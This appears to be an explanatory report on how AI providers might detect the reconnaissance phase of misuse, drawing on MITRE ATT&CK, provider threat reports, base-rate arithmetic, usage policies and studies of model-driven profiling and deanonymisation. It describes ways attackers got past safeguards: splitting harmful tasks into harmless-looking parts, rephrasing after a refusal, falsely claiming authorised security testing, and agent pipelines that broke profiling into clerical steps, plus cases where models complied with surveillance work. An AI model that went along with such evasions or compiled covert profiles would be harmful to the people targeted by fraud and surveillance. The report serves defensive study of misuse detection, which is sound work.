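# Detecting the Reconnaissance Phase of AI Misuse

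## Reconnaissance in AI misuse and why single requests hide it

AI providers, the companies that run models for other people to use, monitor their services for misuse such as fraud, hacking and harassment. Much of this monitoring looks for requests that are harmful on their face. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) notes that many detection systems assume such a request will appear somewhere within a single conversation. But an attack on a person or company usually begins with research on the target, which security practitioners call reconnaissance. This research looks much like the daily work of recruiters, journalists and sales staff. To detect it, a provider has to recognise from ordinary-looking activity that an attack may be coming, before anyone has asked for something a model ought to refuse.

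An invented case shows the difficulty. On a Monday, a user with a new account pastes in the public profile of a manufacturing firm's finance director and asks for a summary of her career. On Wednesday, the user asks for a list of her colleagues and their job titles, compiled from the firm's website and press releases. The following Tuesday, the user uploads recordings of three talks she gave at industry conferences and asks for transcripts. That Friday, the user asks how her company approves payments.

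Recruiters routinely ask for summaries of people's careers, and salespeople ask who someone's colleagues are so they know who to call. Conference organisers and students ask for transcripts of talks, and a supplier with an overdue invoice has good reason to ask how the customer approves payments. A reviewer who saw any one of these requests would rightly allow it.

When the requests come from one account within two weeks and all concern the finance director, they also fit a fraud in which someone imitates her, in writing or with a cloned voice, and tells one of her staff to send money. Microsoft, in a March 2026 account of how attackers use AI, lists voice cloning to impersonate executives among the behaviours it has observed. The pattern doesn't prove fraud, since a consultant preparing to sell the director payment software might make the same requests in the same two weeks. But together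 the requests make fraud likely enough to deserve a second look, which no single request does.

### What security practice means by reconnaissance

The common vocabulary comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The catalogue separates tactics, an attacker's reasons for acting, from techniques, the ways of acting. It currently has fifteen tactics, and the first two cover preparation. In reconnaissance, the attacker tries to "gather information they can use to plan future operations". In resource development, the attacker tries to obtain or build what the operation will need, such as accounts, web domains, software or false identities.

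Most of the invented case fits the first tactic closely. MITRE ATT&CK's *Reconnaissance* page lists collecting employees' names, identifying who holds which role, and learning the details of an organisation's business operations, which would include its payment approvals. The transcripts are harder to classify because the provider sees the same upload whether the user wants to know what the director talks about, which is reconnaissance, or wants material for imitating her, which begins to overlap with resource development. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Development* page includes synthetic voice recordings and written content that impersonates a known individual.

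Reconnaissance is gathering information about a target before attacking it. Preparatory activity is broader and includes other early work, such as building fake personas. The difference matters for detection because reconnaissance concerns a real person or organisation, whose name tends to recur, while persona-building can go on for weeks without an identifiable victim. For example, Microsoft suggests that operatives posing as remote IT workers might ask for a hundred Greek names to prepare false identities, and such a request mentions no particular target.

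ATT&CK describes network intrusions, but its definition of reconnaissance also applies to fraud, which may not involve an intrusion. A fraudster who phones the accounts department posing as the finance director needs to learn about her first. MITRE ATT&CK's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), an entry added that March, covers the use of language models to identify targets, research an organisation's structure and staff, and find a plausible pretext for approaching them.

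### Why defenders want to act early and seldom could

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, about 2011), written at the defence company Lockheed Martin, makes the classic argument for early action. It describes an intrusion as a "kill chain" of seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. The attacker has to complete every phase, so a defender can defeat the attempt by blocking any one of them. A defender who first notices the attack in a late phase can assume that the earlier ones have already succeeded. MITRE (2012) likewise saw the early steps as the chance to act before the attacker has a foothold. The reason to act early is even clearer with payment fraud, because a warning to the accounts department may be enough before the transfer, whereas afterwards the company is trying to get money back.

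However, breaking one link in the chain stops only one attempt. Hutchins and colleagues were writing about adversaries who return repeatedly, and they expected defenders to learn from each attempt as well as stop it. An actor (the person or group behind one or more accounts) who loses an account during reconnaissance keeps whatever the model has already supplied.

The target of an attack has rarely been able to see this stage, despite the advantages of acting early. Hutchins and colleagues listed defensive tools for each phase of an attack. For reconnaissance they could list only two, web analytics to detect it and firewall rules to deny it, compared with five for the phase in which an attacker controls machines already compromised. According to the security training organisation SANS, part of the difficulty is that reconnaissance often looks like someone browsing a website, with none of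 the technical scanning that a network tool might catch. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020) says that such activity is so common that alerts on it would mostly be false, that much of it happens where the target cannot see it, and that defenders may do better to concentrate on later stages.

The finance director's firm might find in its server logs that somebody read the management page, but it will have no record of anyone looking up her career on a networking site or watching her talks on a video site.

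When the actor does this work through an AI service, the firm still can't see it, but the provider receives the questions themselves, often with the target's name in them. There is good evidence that attackers use models for early work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic banned over one year for malicious cyber activity. It finds that 69% had used Anthropic's models to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware, and only 6.5% to move through a network after breaking in. But the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and a request for malware is far easier to recognise than a request for somebody's career history, so we can't tell from these figures how much profiling goes unnoticed. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes one North Korean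 group whose profiling of defence companies "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance".

### What a provider can see

A provider's view is made up of several kinds of record, and each has its own blind spot.

| Record | What it would contain in the invented case | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The question about payment approvals | The reason for asking |
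| Answer | The list of colleagues as the user received it | What the user did with the list |
| Uploaded file | The recordings of the talks | Any other use of the same recordings |
| Tool call (an action the model takes through other software, such as a web search) | Searches for the firm's staff pages | Searches in the user's own browser |
| Conversation | Everything the user asked in one sitting | The earlier requests, if each began a new conversation |
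| Account | All the requests, with their dates | Requests from a second account |
| Payment data | The billing name and country | Whether the payer is also the user |
| Network data | Internet address, device and time of use | Which person sits behind a shared address |

In a typical set-up, such as the one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a defender receives requests from tens of thousands of users and monitors the actions and outputs of the AI agents that serve them. A provider that runs the model on its own machines can also monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing each piece of text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small classifier (a model that sorts activity into categories or gives it a risk score) that reads these activations.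 They give a monitor more information than the text alone, but they don't show why a stranger wants a transcript.

Not every provider has all of these records. Many people use a model through a product built by another business, which is the provider's API customer. The provider may then see only the business's account and be unable to tell its end users apart. Some customers also have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. A monitor can still judge each of these requests as it arrives, but it cannot compare them with requests from earlier days.

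Other activity never reaches the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers rarely keep to one platform and may use different models at different stages. A report of the same title from a few months earlier (2025) described an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. In the invented case, the user could clone the voice on a specialist audio service, so the chat provider would have only the research and the audio company only the voice sample.

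A provider receives no data from models that people run on their own computers. *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025), a blog post on one provider's disclosures, predicted that attackers would move to local models within a year and that providers would no longer be able to observe them. Providers can still observe some attackers, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations on its hosted models up to August 2026. No provider can count how many actors have left for local models. A provider also cannot hear the telephone call to the accounts department, so it may never learn whether a suspicion was correct.

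### Reconnaissance, task splitting and probing

Two other kinds of behaviour also come in small and puzzling pieces, and it is easy to confuse them with reconnaissance.

Task splitting, or decomposition, means dividing a job that a model would refuse into parts that look harmless and asking for each part separately. Isak and Dressman tested it on nine models with two harmful tasks. The attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when the parts followed one another in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Splitting made little difference for some models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also found decomposition more effective than leading jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions.

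Someone who splits a task is hiding a product the provider forbids, and a monitor can in principle look for its components, whereas reconnaissance may have no forbidden product. If the user had asked outright for a briefing on the finance director, her team and her firm's payment process, a model might reasonably have written it, since sales departments commission such briefings. The harm lies in what the user does afterwards. A single operation can include both task splitting and reconnaissance. In one of Isak and Dressman's illustrations, the first part of a split task is to find a named person's email address, which is reconnaissance.

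Probing targets the provider itself. The user sends requests to find out what the model refuses, rewords them, claims to be a security analyst, and tries again. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors "continuously test our safeguards", and Microsoft discusses attempts to get round safety controls under a separate heading from reconnaissance. Probing tends to leave a run of refusals, whereas the user in the invented case gets a helpful answer every time and has no need to test any limit. A provider that looked only for accounts with many refusals would miss this user and would find curious teenagers and professional security testers along with some attackers.

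### The terms for measuring a monitor

A provider needs to know how often its method of detecting reconnaissance is right. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts and 10 of them are being used to prepare an attack. The base rate, the share of all accounts being used this way, is 0.1%. A monitor flags 9 of the 10, so its recall, the share of attackers' accounts that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 100 of the 9,990 innocent accounts, so its false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that it flags, is about 1%.

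Even with results this good, the reviewer's queue holds 109 accounts, of which 9 are preparing an attack and 100 are innocent. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are correctly flagged, is therefore about 8%. It is this low because innocent accounts vastly outnumber the others, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

When set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, Alfano and colleagues' classifier catches 93.1% of the harmful passages in its test data, against 72.7% for a language model that reads only the text. That is a real advance in recall, but the results are for passages and sessions of work with an AI agent, and for cyber misuse that is visible in the work itself. An account monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent users in the example above would put about 500 of them in the queue.

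The same terms explain why a rule about single requests does so badly here. A rule that flagged every request to summarise an executive's career might have excellent recall, because it would catch the user who is studying the finance director, but it would also flag every recruiter who makes the same request. Far fewer innocent accounts ask about the career, colleagues, recorded talks and payment process of the same person within two weeks, so a rule that requires all four has a much lower false positive rate. Its recall is also lower, because it misses an actor who transcribes the talks on another service.

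## What providers' published cases show about early signs

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on attackers they have removed from their services. These reports are the best public evidence of what reconnaissance looks like to a provider. They usually describe the attackers' requests in some detail but less often explain how the company found the account. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether the provider recognised something in the requests or already knew the attacker from elsewhere.

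The reports refer to groups by code names. Google's analysts track groups such as UNC6418 and APT42 through several kinds of evidence, including investigations of break-ins. Anthropic's code names begin with GTG, for "generative threat group".

### Research that came shortly before an attack

Research and attack match most closely in the case of UNC6418, a group that Google has not tied to any country. In the last quarter of 2025, it used Google's model Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw it target all of those accounts with phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or plant malware). The campaign concentrated on Ukraine and the defence sector. Gemini's records therefore contained a list of people to warn before the first phishing message was sent.

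Google does not say how long the interval was, or whether anyone read the requests before the phishing began. If analysts noticed the phishing first and then searched Gemini's records for the addresses, the case shows only that the records contained evidence of the preparation. The requests were also more suspicious than those in the invented case of the finance director, because salespeople routinely look for email addresses but have no use for other people's credentials.

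The link between research and attack is looser in the case of Temp.HEX, a group based in China. It used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on specific people, including some in Pakistan, and on the structure and operations of separatist organisations in several countries. Google saw no attack resulting directly from this research, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. An early warning to the people it had researched might not have reached the people it later targeted. A doctoral student writing about separatist movements would also ask Gemini for much the same material.

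APT42, which works for the Iranian government, searched for the official email addresses of particular organisations and researched possible business partners to find a believable reason to make contact. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get that person to respond. A genuine recruiter might read the same biography but would have no need to invent a persona to gain the candidate's trust. The request for a persona is therefore a better sign of misuse than the earlier research, but it comes later, when the actor is nearly ready to write to the target. Google does not connect these requests to a particular later attack.

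The North Korean group UNC2970 is the hardest of the four to tell from ordinary users. Its members pose as corporate recruiters, and they used Gemini to research large cybersecurity and defence companies, their technical jobs and what those jobs pay. Real recruiters need the same information, so the questions alone give even a good monitor almost no sign of misuse. It would also need information about the account, such as where it connects from or what else its owner has done.

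Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind all four groups' activity, but it gives no dates, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the preparation it interrupted.

In a later report, from May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes similar research without naming the groups behind it. Attackers asked models for the hierarchy of particular departments in large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and for lists of those companies' outside partners. These requests closely resemble the invented case, in which the user wanted the names and job titles of the finance director's colleagues. Google says such details help attackers write convincing messages to staff with access to sensitive data or systems.

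One attacker in Google's May report wanted to know the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer, and asked an AI model to find photographs of the person using it. Few people with an honest interest in somebody would ask for that, so such a request deserves more weight than one for an organisation chart. Monitors will seldom see one, however. Google notes in the same report that attackers mostly use models as everyone else does, for research and for solving technical problems.

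### When the profile is already the harm

Phishing research does little damage until somebody sends the message, but surveillance is harmful in itself. A dissident whom a security service has located and classified has already been harmed, even if the service takes no further action. Anthropic's usage policy therefore prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling in themselves, so the company does not have to prove that an attack would have followed. Four cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show how far such work can go before a ban.

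Anthropic stopped GTG-54009 earliest. In June 2026 it banned the account of an actor who was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The actor gave Claude, Anthropic's model, about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for every answer. The platform sorted people into six groups, including clerical, military and diaspora. The actor also produced more than 255 synthetic social media accounts, whose posts took both sides of Iranian politics.

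Anthropic linked the account to a surveillance company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described one of the company's brochures, which included later steps in which fake accounts join private chat groups, collect member lists and then carry out phishing. Anthropic caught the activity in its pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had yet taken those steps against real targets. Classifying posts by political leaning would not have been enough to show misuse, since pollsters and academics do it too, but the invented people are harder to explain as legitimate work.

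GTG-14010, an actor whose aims matched those of Chinese state security, had got much further. It used its own tools to extract conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to turn them into structured records in Chinese. The records included profiles of people in Syria who might be receptive to an approach because of money troubles, separation from their families or disillusionment. The actor also noted who had relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, because the authorities could pressure those relatives.

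Over several days, the actor then tried to recruit people who might have access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army, and offered money for reports on those units. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they came in, and played an expert checking whether the deception was convincing. It declined some other requests, including help with covert interrogation. The actor had approached real people before being banned.

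The profiles could have given an earlier warning, because the details the actor requested about each person were more revealing than the number of people it asked about. Recruiters sort candidates by skill and experience, and an aid organisation might well sort people by financial need, but neither has a reason to record whose relatives a government could threaten.

GTG-14021 is a cluster of accounts that Anthropic links to local police and state security bodies in China. Its plainest requests did not clearly indicate misuse. One user asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and details of film screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights gathering. Marchers, reporters and owners of cafés along the way also ask for a march's route.

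The account's other activity made the questions look more concerning. The same bureau produced daily briefings from government templates, which called major human rights organisations hostile forces, and it wrote a manual that told staff to have Claude act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. Anthropic admits that its safeguards performed unevenly across the cluster. In one operation Claude refused a request but complied when the user rephrased it, and in another it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic does not report whether anyone used the details of the march.

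GTG-30004, an actor linked to Iran, started with an existing list of targets. It built an automated tool around Claude to gather public information on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. At the same time, it worked on disguising a program that steals passwords. Anthropic doesn't say how far the operation had progressed when it intervened or what happened to the profiles. A monitor could have caught this actor through the malware alone, so the case is weak evidence that profiling can expose an actor.

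### Questions about critics and letters to officials

OpenAI's cases include some of the most ordinary requests in any of these reports. In October 2025, OpenAI described users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model found only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. OpenAI compares such use to an internet search. A journalist might have asked either question, so OpenAI must have banned these users largely because of their apparent government links, but it does not explain how it established those links.

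OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a longer sequence under the name Operation "Silver Lining Playbook". A small set of accounts, probably run from China, asked where US federal offices are, which states have the most federal agencies and officials, and which online forums people in economics and finance use to look for work. They also asked about individuals, such as presenters at the broadcaster Voice of America, and what those people had said in past interviews.

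The users also had ChatGPT draft emails from a supposed consulting firm in Hong Kong, offering state officials and policy analysts well-paid advisory work. For one email, a user uploaded screenshots of the recipient's LinkedIn profile so that the model could personalise the flattery. In the emails, the users always tried to move the conversation to a video call. From one account, a user asked for simple instructions for installing a program that swaps faces in live video.

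OpenAI acknowledges that some of these requests looked like ordinary recruitment letters or an ordinary software installation. Together, the requests suggest a plan to meet officials on camera using someone else's face, but OpenAI says only that the users may have intended to recruit the officials for a foreign power. It found no sign that anyone had replied, and it could not tell whether the users had sent the emails. The evidence therefore shows only that the ban came after the research and around the time of any first contact.

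Another case in the same report shows that refusing a request may not stop a campaign. In mid-October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and cartoons online, most of which had attracted almost no attention. OpenAI learned what happened after the refusal only because the user returned to ChatGPT and described it.

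OpenAI's later reporting still shows deception alongside dull clerical work. In one influence operation in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also had ChatGPT extract usernames from text, turn them into links to X or YouTube and format the results for a spreadsheet, which are routine tasks for marketing assistants.

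### What led the providers to these accounts

Some of the published cases include an explanation of how the company found them. The table lists seven, most of which concern influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), because Anthropic makes a point of explaining how it found the cases in that part of its September report. The case of the fake workers comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities.

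| Activity | Provider | What led the provider to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Anthropic | A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender |
| Articles against the West for African news sites | OpenAI | A lead from Meta |
| North Koreans in remote jobs | Anthropic | Public reporting, then privately shared intelligence |
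| About 70 invented news sites | Anthropic | Continuing investigations into influence operations in the region |
| An election manipulation platform in Malaysia | Anthropic | Internal detections |
| A grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Anthropic | A classifier that blocked a request |

In the first four rows, someone outside the company supplied the starting point. The virus case began with a single request that a classifier could flag as dangerous, and reconnaissance lacks such a request. "Internal detections" might mean that a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour, or that an account matched an address or device Anthropic already had on file.

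Providers give no comparable explanation for the profiling cases. Prior knowledge must have helped with the groups Google reported. Its analysts already knew that UNC2970 impersonates recruiters, which makes the group's questions about salaries more suspicious than they would otherwise be. Google says of its government-backed cases in general that the activity triggered Gemini's safety responses and that the company took broader action based on the attackers' own security lapses. That statement covers malware development as well as research on people, so it doesn't show whether a question about somebody's job ever triggered a safety response.

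OpenAI's October report gives a clearer example of a provider using outside knowledge. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that wrote phishing messages and looked into using another company's model to compile lists of targets automatically. Their activity overlapped with that of groups tracked by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one instance, someone had reportedly used the same email address to open a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages. Such a match is strong evidence and requires no judgement about the content of a conversation. But it is possible only after the phishing messages have been sent, so it can help protect only people the group has not yet approached.

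The North Korean workers show why a provider might need such help. Anthropic classified 61% of their activity as front-end development, the ordinary work of building the visible part of websites. The fraud lay in who was doing the work and under what name, so even a careful reading of the code would not have exposed it.

Silver Lining Playbook comes nearest to a case that a provider could have recognised from its own records. The users wrote in Chinese, kept mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Many honest people do the same, so these details mean little by themselves. But the users also claimed to work for a Hong Kong firm while writing in simplified characters, and people from Hong Kong typically use traditional ones. A contradiction between users' claims about themselves and their behaviour is a much better sign than their language or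 location. However, OpenAI lists these details as evidence of who the users were, and may have noticed them only after something else drew its attention.

None of these reports clearly documents a provider finding an actor through reconnaissance alone, without a lead from outside intelligence or an openly harmful request. GTG-54009 may be such a case, since Anthropic says its findings independently corroborated the earlier journalism, but the company does not say what first made it look. The lack of documented cases is little evidence either way about whether providers can detect actors like this, because they have good reason not to publish their methods in reports that attackers also read. OpenAI says it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges because many requests could be either innocent or abusive.

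Some attackers complete their reconnaissance and do a great deal of damage before a provider reports stopping them. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes GTG-2002, a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to scan thousands of entry points into private networks. The criminal gave the agent standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. By the time Anthropic disclosed the case, the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic began to develop a classifier for this type of activity only after the attacks.

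### What 832 banned accounts reveal about early techniques

Individual cases can't show which signs are common. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic come closer to showing this with a study of 832 banned accounts. The accounts date from March 2025 to March 2026, and Anthropic found them through both automated safeguards and human investigations.

Anthropic summarized what each account had done, and the researchers matched the techniques in these summaries to entries in MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, across 482 techniques. The researchers also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

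In preparation, 69% of the accounts developed capabilities and about 65% tried to disguise files or code. But these common activities hardly distinguished the most dangerous actors from the least. Resource development and targeted phishing were each about as common among the highest-risk actors as among the lowest-risk ones.

The number of techniques an actor used was also only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together exactly). The typical actor used 16 techniques. The most dangerous actor in the study, a state-sponsored group that had Claude carry out much of an espionage campaign autonomously, used 30, but several low-risk actors used more than 30.

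Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network after breaking in, was by far the strongest marker of risk among the techniques. The 54 actors who used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set.

The scoring may account for some of this difference. An actor already inside a victim's network will tend to score higher for harm, and the researchers list lateral movement among the techniques with the greatest weight in their scores. They found that removing technical skill from the score left the ranking almost unchanged, but that check does not show how far lateral movement identifies dangerous actors and how far it is simply the danger that the score measures.

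Even at face value, the finding is discouraging for early detection, because the techniques that appear early enough to be useful are the weakest indicators of how dangerous an actor is. A monitor that waited for lateral movement would have missed 778 of the 832 actors and flagged the other 54 only after they were inside a target's network. Its lead time, the interval between a justified alert and the attack, would be negative.

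All 832 accounts in the study belonged to people whom Anthropic had judged malicious, so the study compares more serious attackers with less serious ones. But a provider looking for reconnaissance needs to know how attackers differ from recruiters and students. A sign that is useless for ranking attackers could still be excellent for finding them. Disguising malware, for instance, is common among attackers of every grade and very rare among everyone else. Because the study includes no innocent accounts, it can't show whether something similar is true of looking up a person's career.

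Its population also leans heavily towards programmers. Four in five of the actors had misused Claude Code, and an account that only asks about people would leave few techniques to match to a catalogue of network intrusions. The finding that early techniques barely separate the actors therefore applies mainly to preparing malware and phishing. It does not measure how well profiling or collecting voice recordings predicts an attack.

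Still, one lesson of the study is that a provider will put many of the wrong accounts at the top if it ranks suspicious accounts by how many techniques they use or how skilled their owners seem. Guru and colleagues conclude that Anthropic should look at how actors connect the stages of an attack, especially when they build software that lets a model move from one stage to the next without a person. In reconnaissance, the equivalent would be a tool like GTG-30004's, which took a list of names and produced hundreds of profiles.

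### Why the cases cannot measure a detector

The cases are useful for deciding which attacker behaviors a monitor should look for, but they are a poor basis for estimating how well it would work.

The companies publish the cases they find interesting. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI calls its examples of Chinese government-linked use a "limited snapshot". These reports mostly cover state-backed groups and large criminal enterprises. They rarely include a man compiling a file on his former wife or a lone fraudster studying one company's accounts department. Such people may well be more common, and they would leave different traces because they would have one target instead of hundreds and no government templates.

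Providers can report only the actors they caught. People who combined their research with malware, propaganda or a request that the model refused were easier to catch, so published reconnaissance tends to appear alongside something worse. An actor who asked a few careful questions about one person and did the rest elsewhere would be missing. Readers therefore cannot calculate a monitor's recall from published cases, because that requires knowing how many attackers it missed.

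The reports include even less information about innocent users. None of the profiling cases gives the number of accounts the monitor flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, or how many of the reviewed accounts turned out to be harmless. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether a provider that banned 20 accounts for profiling examined 25 accounts to find them or 25,000. Its method would be very precise if it examined 25, but if it examined 25,000, its staff would have read the private conversations of nearly 25,000 people who did nothing wrong.

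Two published figures give a rough idea of how many innocent people a monitor might flag. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had chosen whom to examine on grounds of suspicion. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out, so a monitor that flagged every conversation containing a scammer's message might catch more potential victims than scammers. Neither figure concerns reconnaissance, but honest users surely research named people at least as often as they ask about suspicious text messages.

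Outcomes are uncertain as well. Anthropic says that it can no longer observe an influence operation once the operation goes live, and relies on public sources and other companies to learn what happened. OpenAI could not find out whether the Silver Lining emails were ever sent. Google could connect UNC6418's requests with later phishing because it also tracks real-world attacks, which a company that only runs a model may be unable to do. Providers need the dates of both the first suspicious request and the attack to measure lead time.

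Hindsight makes these early signs harder to judge. A reader who knows that UNC2970 impersonates recruiters will find its salary questions sinister, and one who has read about Chinese state security will see a threat in a question about a parade route. The providers also chose the most telling requests from what may have been months of activity. A fairer test would mix the early requests of banned accounts with those of ordinary recruiters, reporters and researchers, remove everything that came later, and ask reviewers who don't know which are which to pick out the attackers. Providers have the records to run such a test, but the published cases do not include one.

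## Telling target profiling and identity scraping from ordinary research

A reviewer trying to tell attackers' early requests from those of recruiters and reporters would naturally start with the provider's usage policy, which sets out what the company can ban an account for. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separate forbidden profiling from permitted research largely by the user's purpose or by the consent of the person being researched, and a request for someone's career history rarely reveals either.

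### What the usage policies forbid and allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules. It forbids users to compile dossiers on people, or unmask the owners of anonymous accounts, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", so a dossier compiled for another reason doesn't break that rule. A separate rule forbids tracking people without their consent, whatever the motive. Tracking includes monitoring their location, online activities, communications or associations, even through data that somebody else collected earlier, and Anthropic also counts facial recognition. The policy also forbids building profiles for sale without people's agreement, but only where the profiles serve some other prohibited use, which seems to leave room for firms that sell lists of business contacts.

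OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, depend more on the kind of information. Users may not aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. A published job history is not private and is rarely sensitive, so summarising one appears to be allowed whatever the user's purpose. Users also may not build facial-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or classify individuals by their behaviour or personal traits. Read literally, that last rule might cover a recruiter who asks which of 50 candidates seem conscientious.

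Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. It forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. It does not mention dossiers or facial-recognition databases, so a file compiled once from public pages may or may not break the rules.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also make different exceptions. Anthropic exempts journalism, authorised security research, and fraud or money-laundering checks that account holders have agreed to, as long as none of this serves a prohibited purpose. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit is large enough. OpenAI has no general exception for journalism but grants exceptions to particular partners case by case.

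None of the three companies mentions private investigators, genealogists or people worried about a stalker, so whether their research is allowed depends on how a reader applies the general rules.

| User | What the policies appear to allow | Where the work comes close to a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Research on people in the news | Unmasking an anonymous account, or gathering private financial details |
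| Recruiter | Summaries of public careers | Letting a model reject candidates without human review |
| Private investigator | Searches of court and company records | Following a person's movements or posts without consent |
| Bank's fraud team | Checks that account holders have agreed to | Files on suspects who are not customers |
| Genealogist | Research on the dead | Addresses and health details of living relatives |
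| Person checking on a stalker | Looking for public records of past violence | Monitoring where the stalker lives or what he posts |

The last row is the most uncomfortable case. A woman whose former partner has threatened her has good reason to find out whether he has moved to her town. She does not want to harm him, so Anthropic's rule on dossiers does not seem to cover her, but its rule on tracking has no exception for self-protection. Her former partner could also tell a model the same story with the roles reversed, and the provider cannot reliably check which of them is typing.

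A reviewer who knew the user's purpose could apply these policies fairly easily, but a monitor has to infer that purpose from what the user asked for and received.

### How much models can find out about a person

In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a system that starts with a person's name and main affiliation and searches the public web for everything else. They tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists and checked every claimed fact by hand. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system produced about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes for less than $3, and 93% of the facts were correct. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it found 70 facts in about five minutes. Human experts found about 15 facts in 18 minutes, all of them correct.

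Computer scientists publish a lot about themselves, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who judged their own results. Using GPT-4.1, the system found about 68 valid facts per person in six minutes. The sample is small, but it suggests that academics are not unusually exposed. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains six or seven false ones, which could ruin a newspaper story but would matter little to a fraudster.

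Gemini's own deep-research feature, which searches and writes reports automatically, refused all 30 times the researchers asked it for a profile. Models rarely refused inside the researchers' system, which divides the work into small clerical tasks such as judging whether a search result is relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused there once in 30 attempts. Adding an instruction to refuse tasks that invade privacy had almost no effect at any stage.

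Models can also infer things that people never state. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues had a team of GPT-4 agents profile 250 pseudonymous Reddit users from their posts and comments, about 857 per user. The agents inferred an average of 86 attributes per user, including occupations, health conditions and relationships. One user's worry about fitting into a small sports car was a clue to his height. The system worked more than 120 times faster than human profilers, at a fiftieth of the cost. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted every one that the system had marked as confident. But because the users were pseudonymous, this check shows only that the inferences followed from the posts.

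The material used to profile a person need not be about them. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), models inferred people's age, education and employment from the advertisements those people had been shown. The best model's average error on age was about a quarter smaller than that of human annotators.

Other experiments tested whether a model can identify the person behind an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a description of each user. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. When it offered a name, it was right 90% of the time.

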